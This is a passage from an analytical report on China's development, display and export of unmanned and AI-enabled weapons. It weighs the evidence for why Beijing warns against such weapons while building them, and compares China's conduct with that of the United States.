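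Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders tried to close this gap in 2021. Their National Security Powers Act would have defined hostilities to include lethal force that American forces use remotely. Congress did not pass it. A required vote would force politicians to defend a remote attack in public and share the blame if it went badly, though it would not bring back the fear of losing soldiers.

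The same rule would do much less in China. The constitution gives the National People's Congress the power to decide on war and peace, but the Party controls the legislature, so a vote would hardly restrain Xi. Limits on where unmanned weapons may go would suit the two countries better, because they don't depend on either country's politics and each could watch the other for violations. Neither government's published accounts of the 2024 and 2026 talks include a proposal for such limits.

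## Do China's weapons programmes fit its warnings?

China is building many of the unmanned weapons that its diplomats said in 2016 would make wars break out more easily, and it sells some of them abroad. The warning has not visibly slowed the PLA, but it may still have been sincere, because a government can fear a weapon and still build it if it expects its rivals to do the same.

### What the PLA has displayed, tested and fielded

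On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded about 100 types of equipment through Beijing. Janes counted seven new types of unmanned aircraft among them. Chen's *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade* identified two combat drones that outsiders had not seen before and two "collaborative combat aircraft", drones that fly alongside crewed jets. Trucks carried two very large underwater drones, the AJX002 and the HSU100. According to Forces News' *Nuclear missiles, robot dogs and laser weapons*, China reportedly has at least five models of very large underwater drone in development, the largest such programme in the world.

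A parade reveals little about whether a weapon works or how many the army owns. Major General Wu Zeke of the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department said before the parade that everything on display would be Chinese-made and in active service. Aita (2025), in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, infers that one new stealth drone is probably entering mass production. Many Western analysts had not expected a closely related model in large numbers before 2029. Aita's inference relies heavily on Wu's statement, and Wu had a strong incentive to make the drone sound ready. The parade showed the drone on a truck rather than in flight.

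Analysts are guessing even at what some of the weapons are for. Janes expects the AJX002 to scout, lay mines, hunt submarines and perhaps attack. The analyst Alex Luck, quoted in The Standard's *Show of might as China displays weapons in military parade*, said only that it was "presumably a reconnaissance design".

Outsiders know least about how autonomous the weapons are, because a weapon's appearance doesn't reveal it. The PLA's own dictionary defines an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found no direct evidence at the time that the PLA had fielded such a weapon.

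Five years later, the PLA was still working out its doctrine for intelligentized warfare and experimenting with AI, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), which mostly covers 2024. The report adds that Chinese exercises increasingly include lessons from Ukraine about AI and unmanned systems.

| System | How far along it is | Who or what controls it |
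|---|---|---|
| GJ-1 and GJ-2 armed drones | In service with the air force by 2020 | Mainly remote operators, though the GJ-1 can land by itself |
| Older tanks and aircraft without crews | Reportedly converted, numbers unknown | Remote operators, perhaps with some autonomy |
| HN-1 underwater glider | Used in a 2018 exercise in the South China Sea | Not disclosed |
| New stealth drone | Paraded in 2025; officials say it is in service | A crew member in a jet flying far behind it, with help from AI |
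| AJX002 underwater drone | Paraded in 2025; officials say it is in service | Not disclosed, but radio barely reaches a submerged craft, so probably its own software for long periods |

The stealth drone matters most for the casualty argument. In Aita's account, the second crew member of a J-20S fighter will direct several drones at once, sending them ahead into the most dangerous airspace while the jet stays far behind. If this works, the PLA can expect to lose fewer pilots in an air battle, even if a person still approves every shot. Converted aircraft could have a similar effect. Kania mentions reports that the PLA might use them to overwhelm Taiwan's air defences during an invasion. Taiwan would then have fewer missiles left to fire at crewed aircraft.

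### AI for command

The PLA also wants AI to help its commanders. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to find American ships and submarines, fuse data from many sensors, or help choose targets. A separate PLA request was for a command system using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, for a group of unmanned vehicles, according to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

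Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so they infer that the PLA is building prototypes and experimenting. They found no requests for major weapons, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because the PLA would be unlikely to advertise a secret weapon to commercial companies. They also left most requests about robots and autonomous vehicles for a later study. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* points to PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, particularly on Taiwan.

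Command software replaces few soldiers at the front, so it does little to reduce the losses leaders expect. It has more effect on the risk of miscalculation, which Chinese diplomats still cite. The PLA asked for programs that would read news and social media and predict political tensions. If such a program mistook a routine American exercise for preparations to attack, Chinese commanders might raise their own alert level, and the Americans would then see a real Chinese move. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the two countries discuss responsible use of these systems to reduce this risk.

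The PLA wants this software partly because, as Probasco and colleagues write, it sees AI as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. In 2018 Kania expected the PLA's habit of centralised control to make it wary of autonomous weapons, since it hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom. But the same distrust can favour automation, because a general who doubts his junior officers may prefer software that carries his orders directly to 80 drones.

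### "There will be no people fighting"

On 24 October 2018, Major General Ding Xiangrong told the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, that China aimed to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers" by exploiting a military revolution based on information and intelligent technology, according to Allen's study for CNAS. Ding was deputy director of the general office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, so his speech is better evidence of military priorities than a diplomat's.

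The next day, Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company, predicted that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting". Zeng, whose company stood to profit if customers believed him, also said that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that growing military use of AI was "inevitable".

Whether his forecast for 2025 came true depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. Under the ICRC's broad definition, some had been in service for decades before he spoke. If he meant machines that routinely decide whom to attack in place of soldiers, he was too early. Aita wrote in September 2025 that it was "only a matter of time" before AI-equipped drones made strike decisions on the battlefield, so such machines were not yet commonplace. Remotely operated drones had become ordinary by then, but soldiers were still dying in huge numbers in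 the war in Ukraine.

Zeng gave no date for his prediction that no humans would do the fighting, so it could still come true. The prediction is the extreme case of the casualty argument, but he presented it simply as the future.

### Who buys the drones?

China has supplied strike-capable drones to Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iraq, Morocco, Myanmar, Pakistan, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Kania found in 2020 that Chinese drones were cheaper than American ones, and that Chinese companies sold to armed forces that American companies could not or would not supply. By then, a state-owned manufacturer had opened factories for its CH-4 drone in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia.

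China's State Council Information Office set out three principles for arms exports in the November 2025 white paper. A sale must help the buyer's legitimate self-defence, must not undermine peace and stability, and must not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. China says it sells only to sovereign states. Buyers must certify who will use the weapons and for what purpose, and promise not to pass them on without China's consent.

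These rules leave Beijing to judge what counts as self-defence. Myanmar, for example, is on the American list of buyers and has been fighting a civil war. If Beijing regards fighting rebels as legitimate self-defence, a drone sale to Myanmar can satisfy the first principle, while the third gives Beijing a reason not to ask how the government uses the drones at home. The rules also do not address whether a buyer will use force more readily if it does not have to risk pilots. If the diplomats were right in 2016, each sale makes another government more willing to use force.

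The three principles also don't distinguish remotely operated drones from autonomous ones. Ziyan, a Chinese manufacturer, sold the United Arab Emirates its Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram drone that customers can order with missiles or a machine gun. Ziyan advertises that the drone "autonomously" carries out missions including precision strikes. This may be marketing for a drone that only flies itself to a target its operator has chosen.

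In October 2019 China's diplomats told the UN that a treaty was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines". A month later Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, complained that Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as fully autonomous.

Drone parts are harder to control than finished drones. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that companies in China have sold components with both civilian and military uses for Iran's drone programme. Other companies sold parts that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used in attacks on ships in the Red Sea. Chinese officials denied responsibility. A private company may evade the rules without the government's approval, but this excuse is weaker for a state-owned company. Ha (2026) reports in *China & Taiwan Update, September 15, 2026* that a state-owned Chinese firm broke sanctions by supplying Russia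 with materials for kamikaze drones, which destroy themselves as they hit their targets. China opposes unilateral sanctions, so the firm may have broken other countries' rules without breaking China's.

### Is China in an AI arms race?

The white paper states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". An arms race usually means that rivals build up their forces quickly in response to each other. By that meaning, the claim that China does not currently engage in one is wrong.

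The PLA measures itself against the United States, which it calls the "strong enemy", and trains against units that imitate American forces. Many of the AI requests that Probasco and colleagues read were for ways to counter American advantages at sea and in space. The white paper says that China develops military AI in line with "global military revolution trends". China's rivals largely set those trends, so by keeping up with them the PLA is responding to its rivals.

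Others are responding to China's weapons programmes. Taiwan's legislature passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion (US$7.3 billion) for unmanned systems (Ha, 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*), presumably with a Chinese attack in mind. In *Peace Disease*, a study of the PLA's weaknesses, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) urge the United States and its allies to produce cheap underwater drones faster because the PLA is bad at finding submarines. Meanwhile, the PLA is asking companies for AI that can find submarines.

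Spending figures are less conclusive. China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year in power, or roughly 6 per cent growth a year. Allen wrote that military spending tripled between 2007 and 2017, or about 12 per cent growth a year. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they don't suggest a sudden surge. Yet the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China bought $158 billion of military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon did, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. That estimate covers all equipment, from ships to rifles, and doesn't show how much was spent on AI.

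A Chinese official could defend the claim by defining a race more narrowly. In its section on nuclear weapons, the white paper says that China will not race other countries in spending, quantity or scale. That promise has some meaning, because a country can build nuclear weapons without trying to match the American arsenal. The white paper gives no such measure for AI, so the second half of the claim, that China will not race in future, is close to untestable.

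### Defence and catching up

China says it is arming for defence. In the white paper, it promises to strike "only after being attacked" and never to seek expansion. But Beijing considers Taiwan its own territory, so it could describe an invasion as defending its sovereignty. The U.S. Department of Defense argues that "active defense", the PLA's basic strategy, includes pre-emptive attacks, and that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The department also has an interest in the matter, since a stronger China helps its case for funding. Still, an army would need landing exercises and long-range strikes to take Taiwan, but would not need them to defend the mainland coast.

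China also argues that it lags behind. Its 2019 defence white paper warned of a "growing technological generation gap", and Ding's speech started from the same assumption. Some evidence supports this. Jones and colleagues, who interviewed military personnel with direct experience of the PLA, expect it to struggle in wartime with joint operations and with targets it has not planned for. They also describe corruption that could leave units with defective weapons and falsified training records. Chinese experts raise similar doubts about China's technology.

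However, the gap in unmanned aircraft has narrowed or closed. The stealth drone that Aita describes closely resembles the American YFQ-42, which first flew only a week before the parade. China also displayed an improved version of a stealth combat drone, a type that the United States does not openly operate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. China could lag overall and still lead in one kind of weapon, but it can't explain the drones in which it is already ahead as an attempt to catch up.

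### How different is the United States?

The United States is building similar weapons and has far more experience using them, including in hundreds of strikes against terrorism suspects. American conduct is therefore the first place to look for evidence that a government uses force more often when its soldiers are safe. The American military also uses an AI program, the Maven Smart System, to support its commanders. American diplomats have opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons more openly than Chinese diplomats have.

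The United States is more transparent than China about its rules for autonomous weapons. Pentagon directive 3000.09, which is public, regulates autonomy in weapons. In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent, and the PLA had not published how it tests such weapons. The American directive permits autonomous weapons, so it shows openness more than restraint.

Both governments describe their own strength as peaceful. The Pentagon's 2025 report says that the United States will be "so strong that aggression is not even considered" and will make its peaceful intentions clear. China's white paper claims that a stronger Chinese military strengthens the forces of peace. American policy is easier to reconcile with American diplomacy mainly because the United States has not called for a ban on the weapons it has built.

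### Why warn against weapons and build them?

**Sincere fear.** Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one country's attempts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The others then arm themselves too, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted to attack.

Suppose a government has to decide whether to build drone swarms without knowing what its rival will do. Using invented numbers, say it values a world without swarms at 10, being the only one to have them at 8, both having them at 6, and being the only one without them at 0. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and building is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. It therefore builds, although it would most prefer a world without swarms. It would hold back only if it were more than 75 per cent sure that its rival would too, and it can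 hardly be that sure when nobody can see from outside how autonomous a drone is.

Allen made the same point from history. Governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them, so he did not treat China's weapons programmes as proof that its warnings were insincere. The U.S. Department of Defense finds that PLA writings show "significant anxiety" about American competition, which supports this explanation. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank said in a private discussion in 2018 that he favoured something like arms control for military robots and AI in cybersecurity, though he thought AI would be unusually hard to monitor.

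A government that feared an accidental war should also take easy steps to prevent one, and China's record is mixed. In 2024 the PLA resumed several kinds of talks with the American military, including a working group on crisis communication. But late that year it refused a meeting with the US defence secretary and ignored a request from America's top general for a call. The Philippines says a Chinese fighter jet fired flares at one of its government planes in August 2024 and came within 15 metres of it. A Chinese offer to let others inspect its weapons, or a decision not to field one that it could build, would be stronger evidence that its warnings are sincere. Most of the anxiety in PLA writings is about falling behind the United States, which is a reason to build unmanned weapons rather than to worry that they make war too easy to start.

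**Pressure on the United States.** Kania suggested in 2018 that China might want to use public opinion against democracies. The PLA's concept of "legal warfare" means using law to restrict and discredit an opponent. In its white paper, China similarly calls on the United States to stop building a global missile defence system and stationing missiles abroad, while describing its own missiles as purely defensive.

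The ban that China proposed on autonomous weapons would do little to restrain the United States, because its definition is so narrow. It covers only weapons that people cannot switch off, and Kania saw no sign that any military wanted one. Allen called the definition the strongest sign that China might be insincere, since China earned favourable publicity for a ban that would be "unnecessary and useless". Looking responsible is therefore a more plausible aim than restraining the United States. The case that China wants to restrain the United States would be stronger if China proposed banning a weapon in which the United States led, and weaker if China accepted a limit on swarms that its own companies were ready to build.

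**Separate institutions.** On 13 April 2018, Chinese diplomats called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The timing suggests that the government was not coordinating its message. Kania thought there might be "daylight" between the diplomats and the PLA. The two also used different definitions, with the PLA's dictionary entry on AI weapons covering far more than the five traits in the diplomats' proposal.

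This explanation fits 2018 better than it fits recent years. The 2025 white paper covers human control, the denial of an arms race and the building of an intelligentized military in one section. A foreign ministry official also told the 2026 summit in Spain that China would keep integrating AI into its forces. The diplomats dropped the warning that unmanned weapons make war easier to start, while the military kept its programmes. If diplomats had kept giving that warning while generals praised the weapons, it would have been good evidence that the two groups speak separately.

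China may be hedging by building autonomous weapons in case there is no treaty, while helping to shape the treaty in case there is one. Kania calls its position "strategic ambiguity" and suggests that China may have kept it vague so that it could stand with the countries seeking a ban and still develop the weapons. Its 2018 proposal to ban the use of the weapons but not their production is a clear example. The PLA's many small, short contracts also suit a buyer that has not committed itself, whereas mass production of the new stealth drone would suggest that it has.

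This explanation's weakness is that it fits almost anything China might do short of disarming or leaving the talks. It describes how China keeps its options open, but not which outcome China would prefer. Evidence against it would require China to give up an option, for instance by accepting inspections or openly rejecting any treaty.

Fear of falling behind the United States probably explains most of the weapons, since it appears in speeches by generals, in PLA writings and in what the PLA tries to buy. Hedging and a wish to look responsible better explain the diplomacy. Chinese leaders would have the same reasons to build the weapons and support a narrow ban even if they had never considered the idea that unmanned weapons make war easier to start.
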